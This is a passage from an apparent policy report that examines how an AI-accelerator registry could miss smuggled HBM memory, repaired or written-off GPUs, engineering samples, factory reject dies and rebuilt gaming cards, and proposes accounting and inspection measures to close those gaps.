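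A teardown could provide better evidence than any of these interviews. TechInsights has found Korean memory in the 910C, but those stacks could have been bought legally in 2024. Memory made in 2025 or later would be much harder to explain as a legal purchase. If the manufacturer could identify a stack, it could use its lot records to date the stack and might also be able to tell which customer had bought it.

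### What South Korean customs found

South Korean customs had uncovered trade violations worth about $560 million by May 2026, more than in all of the previous year. Roughly a third involved strategic goods, including chips exported without permission or under false declarations. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports these figures but gives no separate amount for HBM.

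These figures still give a rough upper limit on how much smuggled HBM customs could have detected. A third of $560 million is about $187 million. If all of that were HBM at the ordinary price of about $650 a stack, it would amount to about 290,000 stacks, or 2% of the stockpile SemiAnalysis describes. At $4,000 a stack, it would be fewer than 50,000, enough for about 6,000 accelerators. The true HBM share must be smaller because the category includes other goods. The figures exclude undetected shipments, which could be far larger.

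Weak processors are only one source of grey-market memory. According to the iXBT report, brokers also sell stacks taken from old NVIDIA accelerators and surplus from manufacturers that cancelled or reduced their projects. The grey-market price therefore can't show how much memory comes from packages built to be taken apart.

### Why a performance threshold misses the package

A registry needs a threshold, or it would have to list the processor in every phone and laptop. The obvious choice is processing performance, which US export rules already use for AI chips. If the registry used the same threshold as the export rules, a package designed to fall below it would also avoid registration.

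The memory would then pass through at least three owners without an entry. A loose stack leaving Samsung or SK Hynix is not a finished unit, and the package later built around it is finished but too slow to require registration. Once removed from that package, the stack is loose again, and it would be recorded only if its new owner registered an accelerator containing it. As with the TSMC dies, the first entry would depend on the person with the most to hide.

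Nobody would have a list of the discarded server processors either, so an inspector wouldn't know which ones to ask for.

### Changes to the rules since the report

The United States tightened its chip controls on 19 November 2026 but appears not to have changed the HBM exclusion. The official summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres that sell computing to Chinese companies, exports to five more countries, and chips that foundries and packaging houses handle. It mentions no change to the rules for memory inside a package. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that the new data-centre control specifically leaves out HBM.

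The provisions on packaging houses could still obstruct some of these shipments. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that foundries and packaging houses now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". A little-known company with a strange order would be an obvious candidate for refusal. However, the requirement applies only if the processor counts as advanced, and designers from Taiwan and many allied countries can still qualify as authorized, so it would catch a weak processor only incidentally.

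Seoul does not seem to have changed its rules by early December. Neither BIS nor the South Korean government had commented on The Information's findings when TechRadar published its account. The smuggler expects stricter enforcement from both countries. According to SBS News, he told The Information that too many others were copying him and that he planned to sell most of his stake in the company in 2027.

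### Counting the stacks

License Exception HBM already requires exporters to count stacks, but such a count would not catch this trade. The comparison ends when the finished packages return from the packaging site, and the totals would match because every stack sent there would come back inside a package. Also, the exception covers packaging in China, whereas the reported schemes used packaging houses elsewhere, where sellers could send HBM without a licence or a stack count.

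To catch this kind of diversion, somebody would have to keep counting HBM stacks after export, until the packages were running in a customer's servers. The starting total would be fairly easy to establish because there are only three large HBM makers. Tracking the stacks after export would be harder, because a stack total is useful only if an official knows where the packages went, and that requires a registry entry for each package.

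### Registering every package that contains HBM

A registry could provide those entries by including any package that contains HBM, whatever the speed of its processor. The extra work would be modest, because most HBM goes to a few large designers whose accelerators would mostly be in the registry anyway. Each new entry should give the number and generation of the stacks, so that an unusual pairing of memory and processor is visible.

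US rules contain a partial precedent, since one of them already counts the presence of HBM against a package. From 2027, the foundry rule of January 2025 makes it easier for packages with more transistors to avoid the presumption that they are restricted AI chips, but only if they contain no HBM, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

Customs paperwork could carry similar information without a registry. The 2024 rule requires an exporter to identify loose HBM by its control number on the commercial invoice. BIS decided not to require a similar label for larger products containing HBM because it considered the controls on those products sufficient. If BIS reversed that decision, a customs officer would learn from the label that a cheap server processor had six stacks of restricted memory beside it.

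Registration is less effective once the package reaches China. An owner could report that the processors had failed and apply to write them off. An inspector could discover that the memory was missing only if the owner had kept the failed packages and the inspector could enter the building. By then the stacks would be in use elsewhere. Registration would work better for identifying suspicious exporters before their next order than for recovering memory.

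### Checking the product and its buyers

BIS could also make the dominant-function test more precise by comparing the memory's bandwidth with what the processor can use. This would catch the most extreme cases, but it would need some margin, because generating text from a trained AI model often needs memory bandwidth more than arithmetic, and designers legitimately build chips with a lot of memory for that purpose. Component value alone would be a poor measure. The memory in NVIDIA's B200 costs far more than the logic dies, even though the chip's main function is processing.

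AI Frontiers proposed another test in February 2026, according to TechRadar. It said BIS should warn exporters about packages whose memory is easy to remove. An honest manufacturer has little reason to want easily removable memory. Applying the test requires examining the package, which packaging houses are better placed to do than customs officers.

The easiest check is to ask who buys the processor. A company ordering thousands of HBM3E stacks should be able to name the server makers that install its chips and the customers that run them. The smuggler in The Information's report would have had trouble doing this if his processors were as useless as he claimed. The conditions in License Exception HBM would have been less effective than this check, even if BIS had applied them to every sale. The ban on distributors would have excluded CoAsia, but the requirement to sell directly to the chip's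 designer would not have stopped a smuggler who owned a design company.

A real start-up may also have no customers when it places its first order. Samsung or SK Hynix could sell it a small quantity and require evidence that those chips were in use before delivering more. False invoices would defeat a check that relied on documents alone. If the registry listed every package with HBM, the memory maker could ask for the serial numbers of the packages made with the last batch and have an inspector try to locate a sample of them before shipping the next.

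## Repair shops, returned units and parts taken from old accelerators

An accelerator can also drop out of a registry after years of recorded service, once its owner has had it written off. Workshops and brokers in China make money by repairing failed units and selling memory from old ones.

### The Shenzhen repair trade

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese firms were repairing NVIDIA accelerators that the United States has banned from export to China (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, carried by BNN Bloomberg). Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen companies offered the service, and that they themselves mostly fixed the H100, launched in 2022, and its predecessor, the A100.

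One of the two firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. Staff test the repairs under data-centre conditions in a room for 256 servers. The company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The other firm rented out GPUs until 2025. It can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the original selling price.

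Repairing H100s appears to make economic sense at the prices Reuters reported, although NVIDIA's spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". A server with eight H20s, the weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for China, cost more than 1 million yuan, or 125,000 yuan per GPU. Repairing an H100, which is better for training, cost at most 16% of that per-GPU price.

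The size of the trade is uncertain. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* extrapolates from the larger firm to all dozen firms, which would give 72,000 repairs a year. That is probably too high, since the only other firm with a published figure has less than half the capacity. Together the two firms can repair at most 8,400 GPUs a year. Reuters' sources said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so that many repairs would correspond to roughly 17,000 to 42,000 GPUs in use. Not all of these were smuggled, because NVIDIA sold the A100 for more than two years before the ban of September 2022 and sold China reduced versions of both chips until 2023.

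A registry would probably still list a smuggled H100 under its last lawful owner outside China. NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so the unit would never return to the company, which might otherwise compare its serial number with the registry entry. Independent repair lets the owner keep using the unit without that check.

Demand for old hardware has grown since. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* cited a DigiTimes report that companies were stripping down used A100s and H100s and rebuilding them into systems for running trained models. By October 2026 the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled, to as much as $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

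There seems to be no public account yet of workshops repairing Blackwell GPUs in similar numbers. NVIDIA began shipping the B200 in larger quantities in 2025, so if the estimate of two to five years is right, most would not need repair before 2027. Their owners will have good reason to pay for repairs, because Blackwell servers are so expensive in China. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s in November 2026, compared with $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States.

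### Which faults end a unit's life

Many of the failures that data-centre operators record need no repair. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s. The driver identified ten of them as GPU faults, and the prescribed response to each of those fault codes was to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. According to *Leto* (2026), ByteDance resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware. *Leto* also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which the share was 73%.

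When a row of memory cells goes bad, the GPU permanently substitutes a spare row, and NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* gives a limit of 512 substitutions. The GPU qualifies for return once substitution fails, for example when another row fails in a memory bank that has already had eight rows replaced for uncorrectable errors. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* adds that Blackwell GPUs first try to switch to a spare memory channel.

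A unit can therefore qualify for return while most of its memory still works. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer, the GPU isolated the error and kept running in 43% of cases after a failed substitution. A buyer who can't get a new GPU might be happy with one that a careful operator would replace.

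Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* lists worn fans, bent connector pins, failed power components and cracked solder joints as repairable, and a cracked die or an interposer that is coming apart as beyond repair. Some of this is the writer's inference about what the workshops can do, but the division makes sense because a technician can reach the parts on the board, while the parts inside the package are much harder to replace.

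When an accelerator's logic die fails, the memory may still be intact, and brokers can sell it. Excessive heat during removal can warp or crack the stacks, according to TechRadar, but a dead B200 would still be worth dismantling. If four of its eight HBM3E stacks survived, they would sell for about $16,000 at the Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000 each. That is half the price Epoch AI infers for a new B200. The older memory in the A100 and H100 is probably worth less.

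### How an authorised return works

Outside China, NVIDIA usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years. The owner runs NVIDIA's diagnostic tool to find out whether the unit qualifies for a return merchandise authorisation (RMA), the vendor's permission to send it back. The table lists the steps in a typical return and the record a registry would need at each one.

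| Step | What happens | What the registry should record |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The owner tests the unit and asks to return it | The fault, the serial number and, if the GPU still runs, a report signed with its key; the owner remains responsible |
| Replacement | The vendor ships another unit | The replacement's new owner and location, and a link to the failed unit |
| Return | The failed unit travels to the vendor | A change of holder, only when the vendor confirms that it arrived |
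| Refurbishment | The vendor repairs the unit and issues it to somebody else | The original entry, with the parts changed and the new owner |
| Scrapping | The vendor or a contractor destroys the unit | The write-off, who witnessed it, and how many dies and memory stacks were destroyed |

A failed unit is easiest to divert on its way back to the vendor. If the vendor sends the replacement first, to spare the customer a long outage, the customer holds two units for a while. If the failed unit never arrives, the vendor can charge for it and close the matter, but the registrar still has to account for it because it may be in a workshop. If the vendor refurbishes a returned unit and gives it a new serial number, the registry will either list one accelerator twice or close one entry and open another with no link between them.

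NVIDIA used $957 million of its provision for returns and warranties in the year to January 2026, up from $219 million the year before, according to *Commitments and Contingencies (Tables)*, part of its filing with the US securities regulator. That would pay for about 30,000 B200s at Epoch AI's inferred selling price, or 150,000 at its estimated production cost. These numbers don't show how many accelerators failed, because the provision covers all of NVIDIA's products and includes returns for reasons other than failure.

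Warranty records can also help investigators. In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters found a server rack's serial number in Chinese loan documents and looked it up in a public warranty database. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that the database identified the rack as a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Gigabyte declined to name the original buyer. A registrar with the legal power to demand that name could have started tracing the sale the same day.

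### Which part carries the registration

Repairs raise the question of whether an accelerator is still the same registered unit after somebody replaces its board, memory or package.

Replacing a fan or capacitor changes nothing that a registry records. Replacing a memory stack changes neither the serial number nor the signing key, and replacing the board changes the serial number but not the key. If a technician instead puts a different processor package on the old board, the serial number still matches the registry entry even though the processor has changed. A diverter could use this swap to give an unrecorded package the serial number of a broken one.

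The package is the best part to register because it does the computing and contains both the memory and the signing key. The entry should also list the board's serial number, which the owner can change by reporting a repair. If the registration were tied to the board instead, a workshop that moved a processor to a new board, as some do with graphics cards, would appear to have made a new unit.

This rule works poorly for dead units, which can't sign anything. The manufacturer might be able to identify a dead die with its own test equipment, but an inspector at a data centre would have to rely on printed markings, which a dishonest owner could alter. The registry should therefore collect a signed report when a fault first appears, while the GPU may still be able to produce one. The entry should also give the number of memory stacks, so that whoever receives the failed package can check that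 none are missing.

### How many working units could leave the record

If a registry listed 1,000,000 accelerators and owners wrote off 5% of them each year, 50,000 units would leave the registry annually. If workshops could repair 40% of those, 20,000 could work again. The remaining 30,000 would contain 240,000 memory stacks, at eight each. If half of the stacks survived removal, they would be enough for another 15,000 accelerators, so salvage could matter nearly as much as repair.

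Operators publish accelerator failure rates, but apparently not write-off rates. The best-known figures come from Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory in 54 days. TrendForce relays a calculation that this amounts to about 9% of GPUs a year, and 27% over three years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, or 17.5% a year. That figure matches the Llama 3 run if one counts all 419 interruptions, including those with other causes, so it is a poor measure of how many GPUs break.

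Meta's rate has since fallen. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Just under a third of these came from the GPU's processor, memory or cooling contact, which is equivalent to about 3.3% of GPUs a year at eight GPUs per server.

Cui and colleagues come closest to counting permanent losses. They followed 848 A100 and A40 GPUs for 855 days. Six had memory errors too severe for automatic correction, and four had failed row substitutions. Staff "likely replaced" these GPUs. Six in 848 over that period is 0.3% a year, excluding GPUs that failed for other reasons.

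| Basis | Annual rate | Units per million | If 40% are repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed write-offs | 5% | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Severe memory errors, Cui and colleagues | 0.3% | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| GPU interruptions, Salpekar and colleagues | 3.3% | 33,000 | 13,000 |
| GPU interruptions, Llama 3 | 9% | 90,000 | 36,000 |
| GPU faults, Lablup | 13% | 130,000 | 52,000 |

Only the assumed row covers write-offs. The interruption rates would equal write-off rates only if every fault permanently disabled a different GPU, and most faults clear with a restart or a reset. Write-offs for breakage are therefore probably below 3% a year in a well-run data centre. Some operators do worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters and that many failures needed repair by the vendor, though the figure doesn't separate GPUs from other hardware.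 The 40% figure is still a guess.

Owners could write off more accelerators because of age than because of breakage. An owner who replaces its accelerators every five years retires 20% of them annually, and most still work. If the registrar accepts "obsolete" as grounds for a write-off, up to 200,000 working units per million could leave the record each year. Owners should be allowed to transfer a working unit but never to write it off.

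The totals depend on how many units the registry covers. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that "tens of millions" of its GPUs were in service in approved countries, though that figure may include GPUs that a registry would leave out. If the registry covered even 10 million units, the 20,000 in the example would become 200,000.

### Closing the gap

The simplest remedy is to make the owner return the failed unit before the vendor ships a replacement. This would be easy to enforce, because the vendor already receives the returns and has a reason to refuse an empty box. Data-centre operators would object to the longer outage, and some to letting hardware leave a secure site. The security objection is weaker for accelerators than for disk drives, because high-bandwidth memory loses its contents without power.

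Owners have a reason to surrender a broken GPU only while they want a replacement from the vendor. Many GPUs will fail after the three-year warranty ends, when the owner gains nothing by returning them. A refundable deposit would help if it exceeded what the broken unit was worth to a smuggler. On the estimate above, the memory alone in a dead B200 could fetch $16,000, so the deposit would have to be at least half the price of a new one. A unit that a workshop could repair and sell in China would be worth far more. Buyers would resist tying up that much money for years, and a fine for missing units would probably be cheaper for honest owners.

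Witnessed destruction covers units of any age. Its main cost would be the loss of usable hardware. If owners had to destroy the 20,000 repairable units in the example, replacing them at $32,000 each would cost $640 million. Repairing them at the Shenzhen firm's prices would cost $28 million to $56 million, though Blackwell repairs may well cost more. Inspectors would cost less, since one person watching 200 modules a day could cover 50,000 in 250 working days, plus travel. Owners and repairers would both have good reason to object to destroying repairable units, so destruction should be compulsory only for units that nobody intends to repair. The witness must also see the whole package destroyed, because a shredded board is no evidence of what happened to the memory.

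Licensing repairers would keep repairable units in use. A licensed workshop would record the identifiers before and after each job and account for every package and memory stack it removed, much as a foundry would have to account for rejected dies. This might add an hour of paperwork to a job that costs a couple of thousand dollars. Independent repairers would fear that NVIDIA could use the licence to keep them out, since it already says that only it and its authorised partners can provide proper support. A government could reduce that risk by issuing the licences itself and requiring NVIDIA to sell parts and diagnostic tools to every holder. Firms in Shenzhen would have no reason to apply unless China joined the scheme.

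The fourth option is to keep broken units on the register. The owner would report a fault and the entry would change to "broken", but stay open until a vendor or licensed repairer took the unit or a witness saw it destroyed. An inspector could then ask to see the broken units along with the working ones. Owners would gain nothing by falsely reporting a smuggled accelerator as broken, because they would still have to show it to the inspector.

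It should be the default, since it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a unit is repairable or to destroy anything. In the example, it would add 50,000 entries a year, each kept until the owner disposed of the unit. Owners would object to storing scrap and to being liable if any went missing. Regular collections by vendors or licensed scrap firms would limit the storage, and a data centre that already tracks serial numbers for warranty claims could keep the list with little extra work.

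## Engineering samples, test shipments and factory scrap

Hardware that a factory makes but doesn't sell may never be entered on a register, including samples of unreleased products, dies that fail their tests and parts for cancelled products. Exporters can also use testing as a pretext for sending finished chips abroad.

### Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit trade, identified 50 export shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS considers the figure an understatement because it counted only chips named in the documents.

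The shipments in the C4ADS data are a tiny part of the trade. In one smuggling case described by The Wire China, a buyer paid $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, which connect up to eight GPUs each. If every board was full, each GPU cost $22,500, and at that price $13.4 million would buy about 600. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, about a thousand times as many. The C4ADS data is more useful as evidence of how exporters describe their goods.

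Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* lists the goods as A100, H100/GH100 and AD102-series GPUs. A100 and H100 are products, while GH100 and AD102 are NVIDIA's names for dies. A die name could mean that the exporter shipped bare packages, but people also use die names loosely for whole cards. The weight would usually show which was shipped, since a server weighs tens of kilograms and a package weighs far less than one kilogram, but some of the high-value records gave no weight.

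*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), a smaller study by the open-source investigations group All Eyes on Wagner, found clearer descriptions on the same routes. It covers six shipments worth $642,060. Etron Vietnam sent eight A100s to ELB International in Hong Kong in July 2024 and sixteen more in October. Both companies apparently have ties to the same Chinese electronics manufacturer. The GPUs would fill one and two server boards respectively, so these shipments look more like data-centre equipment than test pieces.

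In early 2025 a Malaysian freight company sent consignments to China labelled "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". GeForce is NVIDIA's gaming brand and does not include an H100. All Eyes on Wagner interprets the baseboard as a single card, but under The Wire China's definition a baseboard could hold eight GPUs. An official estimating quantities from customs descriptions could therefore be wrong by a factor of eight.

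Tom's Hardware suggests that Vietnam's chip-testing plants provided a good excuse for sending chips there from Taiwan. Chips do travel between test sites, sometimes more than once, and a customs officer can't tell from a box whether its contents are going to be tested. But a chip sent for factory testing would normally go back to its manufacturer or on to a server maker, and some of these chips went to Hong Kong, where ELB and Profit New dominated the imports. Profit New handled $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, nearly two-thirds of the value of all 50 shipments. There is little evidence that testing was used as a cover story, because Tom's Hardware names no plant that tested the chips and quotes no exporter who claimed to be testing them.

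None of these descriptions clearly refers to a sample or a loose die. A registry of finished units would have listed most of the goods before they reached Vietnam or Malaysia, and the registrar would then have had to notice that they had moved on. The new US export rule of November 2026 will help on only one of the three routes. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), it applies to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil, which leaves out Vietnam and India.

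### Who holds engineering samples

An engineering sample is a pre-production unit made for testing and development. The first samples go to the designer's laboratories. Later ones go to server makers, software developers and large customers, who need working hardware before the product goes on sale. In *NVIDIA GB300 To Feature Enhanced Specifications* (2025), TrendForce expected server makers to be working on early samples of GB300 systems around May 2025, with shipments of full racks growing from the third quarter. In *NVIDIA's next-gen GB300 AI server mass production might not happen until 2026*, TweakTown relayed a later schedule, in which customers would get test samples in the last quarter of 2025 at the earliest. Either way, other companies hold working accelerators for months before volume sales begin.

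Samples also cross borders legally. When the United States stopped exports of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, it still authorised the exports NVIDIA needed to keep developing the H100, according to a company filing quoted by the hardware news outlet Gamers Nexus.

Chipmakers commonly lend samples under confidentiality agreements, so the main record is a private list of loans. NVIDIA does not seem to publish how many samples it makes, how it numbers them or how many come back. It is unclear whether its early samples contain the same signing key as production units. If they don't, a registry that relied on the key would not recognise them.

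### The unusual A100 cards

Some odd A100 cards that Chinese sellers were offering by 2024 are the most likely case of leaked accelerator samples. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA A100 “Ampere” GPUs With 7936 Cores Being Sold In China* that they had 15% more processing cores than the standard product. Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market* describes an engineering board with three power connectors, where the standard card has one. The 96-gigabyte version sold for $18,000 to $19,800. An observer quoted in Progressive Robot's *NVIDIA A100 “Ampere” GPUs With 7936 Cores Being Sold In China* was surprised that some cards dating from 2020 were only then turning up.

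The board suggests a prototype, but NVIDIA could also have made the cards for a particular customer. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, notes that NVIDIA seems to have sold European computing centres A100s with non-standard amounts of memory, including a 96-gigabyte version for the Alps system. Tom's Hardware leaves both explanations open. Even if the cards were samples, a card made in 2020 could have entered China legally, because the ban came two years later. The cards are therefore only weak evidence that samples are diverted, and no evidence of smuggling.

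### The rack that Gigabyte called a sample

After Bloomberg traced a GB300 NVL72 rack in Shanghai to Gigabyte, the company checked the serial numbers and found that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte called the rack a sample and said that it had obtained the necessary export permits and that its agreements barred resale to restricted destinations. It did not know how the rack had reached China.

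Gigabyte is the only source for much of this. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes that the company has not published the licence. An AFP report, Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), is more cautious about the match, saying Gigabyte was still investigating whether the two racks were the same.

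"Sample" probably meant a first unit for the customer to try, not an engineering sample in the strict sense. The rack was a complete system with serial numbers in a public warranty database, and Gigabyte later made smaller deliveries to the same customer. At the US per-GPU price of an eight-GPU B300 server, the rack's 72 GPUs would be worth about $5 million.

A registry exemption for samples, written with one or two prototype cards in mind, would cover 72 GPUs in a single shipment, because the product comes as a whole rack. Without the exemption, the registry would have listed the Malaysian buyer. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia's trade minister has asked NVIDIA to disclose its buyers there, and that his government admits it has no specific law against re-exporting the hardware.

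### Rejected and partly working dies

Factories produce far more rejected dies than samples. After a wafer is tested and sawn into dies, a machine picks up the good ones and leaves the rejects on a sheet of adhesive film. A designer that pays by the wafer has bought the rejects too, though a test or packaging company may have them.

Many imperfect dies are still usable. The A100's die has 128 blocks of computing circuits, but the product uses only 108, according to Tom's Hardware's launch article, *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. A die can have up to 20 faulty blocks and still become an ordinary A100. The rejects are dies with more faulty blocks, or with a fault in something the whole die needs, such as its connection to memory.

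A buyer who can't get new accelerators might still want a die with 90 working blocks, which would have five-sixths of the A100's computing circuits. The buyer would also need a package and firmware that accepted the reduced die, which only the die's designer could easily make. There seems to be no public case of anyone building accelerators from rejected AI dies taken from a factory.

NVIDIA lists the A100 die at 826 square millimetres, which allows about 60 candidate dies on a wafer. If 70% pass, each wafer leaves 18 rejects, and 10,000 wafers leave 180,000. If 5% of those rejects are usable, a diverter could obtain 9,000 dies from this scrap, enough for 4,500 packages with two dies each. The good dies from the same wafers would be enough for 210,000 such packages.

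| Usable share of rejects | Usable dies | Two-die packages | Compared with packages from good dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 900 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 18,000 | 9,000 | 4.3% |
| 25% | 45,000 | 22,500 | 10.7% |

These shares are assumptions, since foundries don't publish this figure. The true share is probably near the bottom of the table for a design like the A100, which already tolerates many faults. It could be much higher for a designer that accepts only perfect dies. A lower yield also leaves more scrap to search. At a 40% yield, each wafer would have 36 rejects, and a usable share of 5% would give 9,000 packages.

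False reporting is a bigger danger than salvage. If the true yield is 70% and the factory reports 65%, three good dies on every wafer count as scrap. Over 10,000 wafers, that is 30,000 dies, enough for 15,000 packages. These dies work perfectly, and nobody has to search the rejects for them. Overstating the reject rate by only 1.5 percentage points would hide as many dies as the 5% salvage case would recover.

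NVIDIA would probably notice a false yield figure, because it pays for the wafers and can compare one lot with another. But if the chip designer is diverting the dies, no honest customer is checking. An outsider would have little chance of spotting the lie, because Epoch AI's estimate of Blackwell's yield spans 30 percentage points.

### Surplus from cancelled products

A designer that cancels a product, or makes less of it than planned, may already have bought the parts. Leftover dies are of little use in other products, so the memory is easier to sell. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* describes brokers selling such surplus but names no manufacturers or products and gives no quantities. Some of the stock may have entered China legally before the memory controls took effect.

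Legitimate buyers also want these parts. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that advanced wafers, memory and packaging were all heavily oversubscribed in 2026, and that some customers were offering double the regular price. For an HBM3E stack, that would be about $1,300, compared with the $4,000 quoted by the broker in Shenzhen. A company with surplus memory should have no trouble selling it legally, but it could get about three times as much on the grey market.

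The memory maker knows who bought each batch first, so the simplest rule would require that buyer to report any resale of unused stacks.

### Registering samples and counting scrap

A registry should open an entry when a package first works as an accelerator, whether or not anyone intends to sell it. For a sample, the entry would name the borrower and the date the loan ends. Designers would object that this reveals unreleased products, so the registrar could seal the entries until launch. Prototypes that stay in the designer's laboratory could go on an annual list instead, to save paperwork.

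Test shipments need a similar entry that lists the same owner and a date for the unit's return. If an A100 sent to Vietnam for testing did not come back on time, the registrar would ask its owner where it was.

The factory should report how many dies passed and failed on each wafer, and an inspector should count the rejected dies before they are destroyed. The count would be short if someone had already removed working dies falsely reported as failures, and a retest would reveal any that were still there. In the example with a false yield of 65%, one declared reject in seven would work, so testing 20 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one working die. The inspector would need the factory's test equipment and some assurance that nobody had altered the test.

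Foundries would resist disclosing reject counts, because the counts reveal their yields, which they guard from competitors. A regulator could receive the counts in confidence, as tax authorities receive company accounts. Factories also have good reason to keep some failed dies to study what went wrong, so the rules should let them hold a declared stock.

Destroying the rejected dies should cost little. An unthinned die of this size weighs about 1.5 grams, so all 180,000 rejects would weigh around 270 kilograms, and a factory could crush them in batches while an inspector watched. Nuclear accounting also defines when material is no longer worth tracking, and a die would reach that point once it was crushed. The inspector should also watch failed packages being destroyed whole, as with units that fail in use.

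## Graphics cards rebuilt on new boards and servers with swapped labels

An accelerator's serial number belongs to its board, and people can replace a board or peel off a label. Factories in China have moved the GPUs from gaming cards onto boards suited to servers. Separately, US prosecutors allege that a group showed inspectors fake servers with serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China.

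### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

NVIDIA's RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gamers, launched in 2022. It uses separate memory chips on the board around the GPU package instead of HBM, so the amount of memory depends partly on the board. In late 2023 the United States restricted exports of the card to China because its total processing performance is about 5,300, above the limit of 4,800.

Soon afterwards, a Baidu forum user described visiting a Chinese factory where workers were moving the GPUs and memory of RTX 4090s to new boards with slimmer, server-style coolers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. TechPowerUp adds that the new boards were made in China and that the cards had reportedly arrived before the ban, which would mean they were not smuggled. Only Wccftech's *Chinese Factories Dismantling Thousands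 of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Gaming GPUs* suggests a volume. All three reports trace back to the Baidu forums, so they are closer to one account than to three independent ones.

Better evidence comes from a finished card that a Russian YouTuber took apart, described in Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. The normal board holds 12 memory chips, for 24 gigabytes, while the new one has chips on both sides, for 48 gigabytes. The card sold for 370,000 roubles, or about $4,400, roughly what the Shenzhen broker wanted for a single stack of HBM3E. Deltia's Gaming's *RTX 4090 48GB VRAM Modded GPU In China Tested; Check Results* reports that the card drew 300 to 350 watts at around 60°C in a game. The new board and cooler evidently work, but a game test shows little about how the card would hold up through weeks of AI work.

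The extra memory chips add capacity but no speed, because the GPU's connection to memory is as wide as before. The added capacity lets the card hold larger models. For example, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits on the rebuilt card but not on the original.

Chinese data centres used such cards. Tech Critter's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB Dumped by Chinese Data Centers* relays a DigiTimes report that some companies were refurbishing and selling theirs because this paid better than renting them out. The RTX 4090D is a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 that NVIDIA designed for legal sale in China. The trade has also moved to the newer RTX 5090. 3DTested's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a video of a production line that rebuilds them for AI servers.

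The amount of computing involved is probably small. One H100 has about three times the total processing performance of an RTX 4090, so 10,000 rebuilt cards would equal about 3,300 H100s, or 0.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China through 2025. The number of rebuilt cards is unknown and could be several times higher.

### Why a list of data-centre products leaves them out

A registry limited to data-centre products would list NVIDIA's L40S, a card with 48 gigabytes of memory, but not the RTX 4090, which NVIDIA sold to gamers. Both cards use the same die, the AD102, and the RTX 4090 has 90% as many processing cores as the L40S (16,384 against 18,176). Once rebuilt, an RTX 4090 does much the same job as an L40S.

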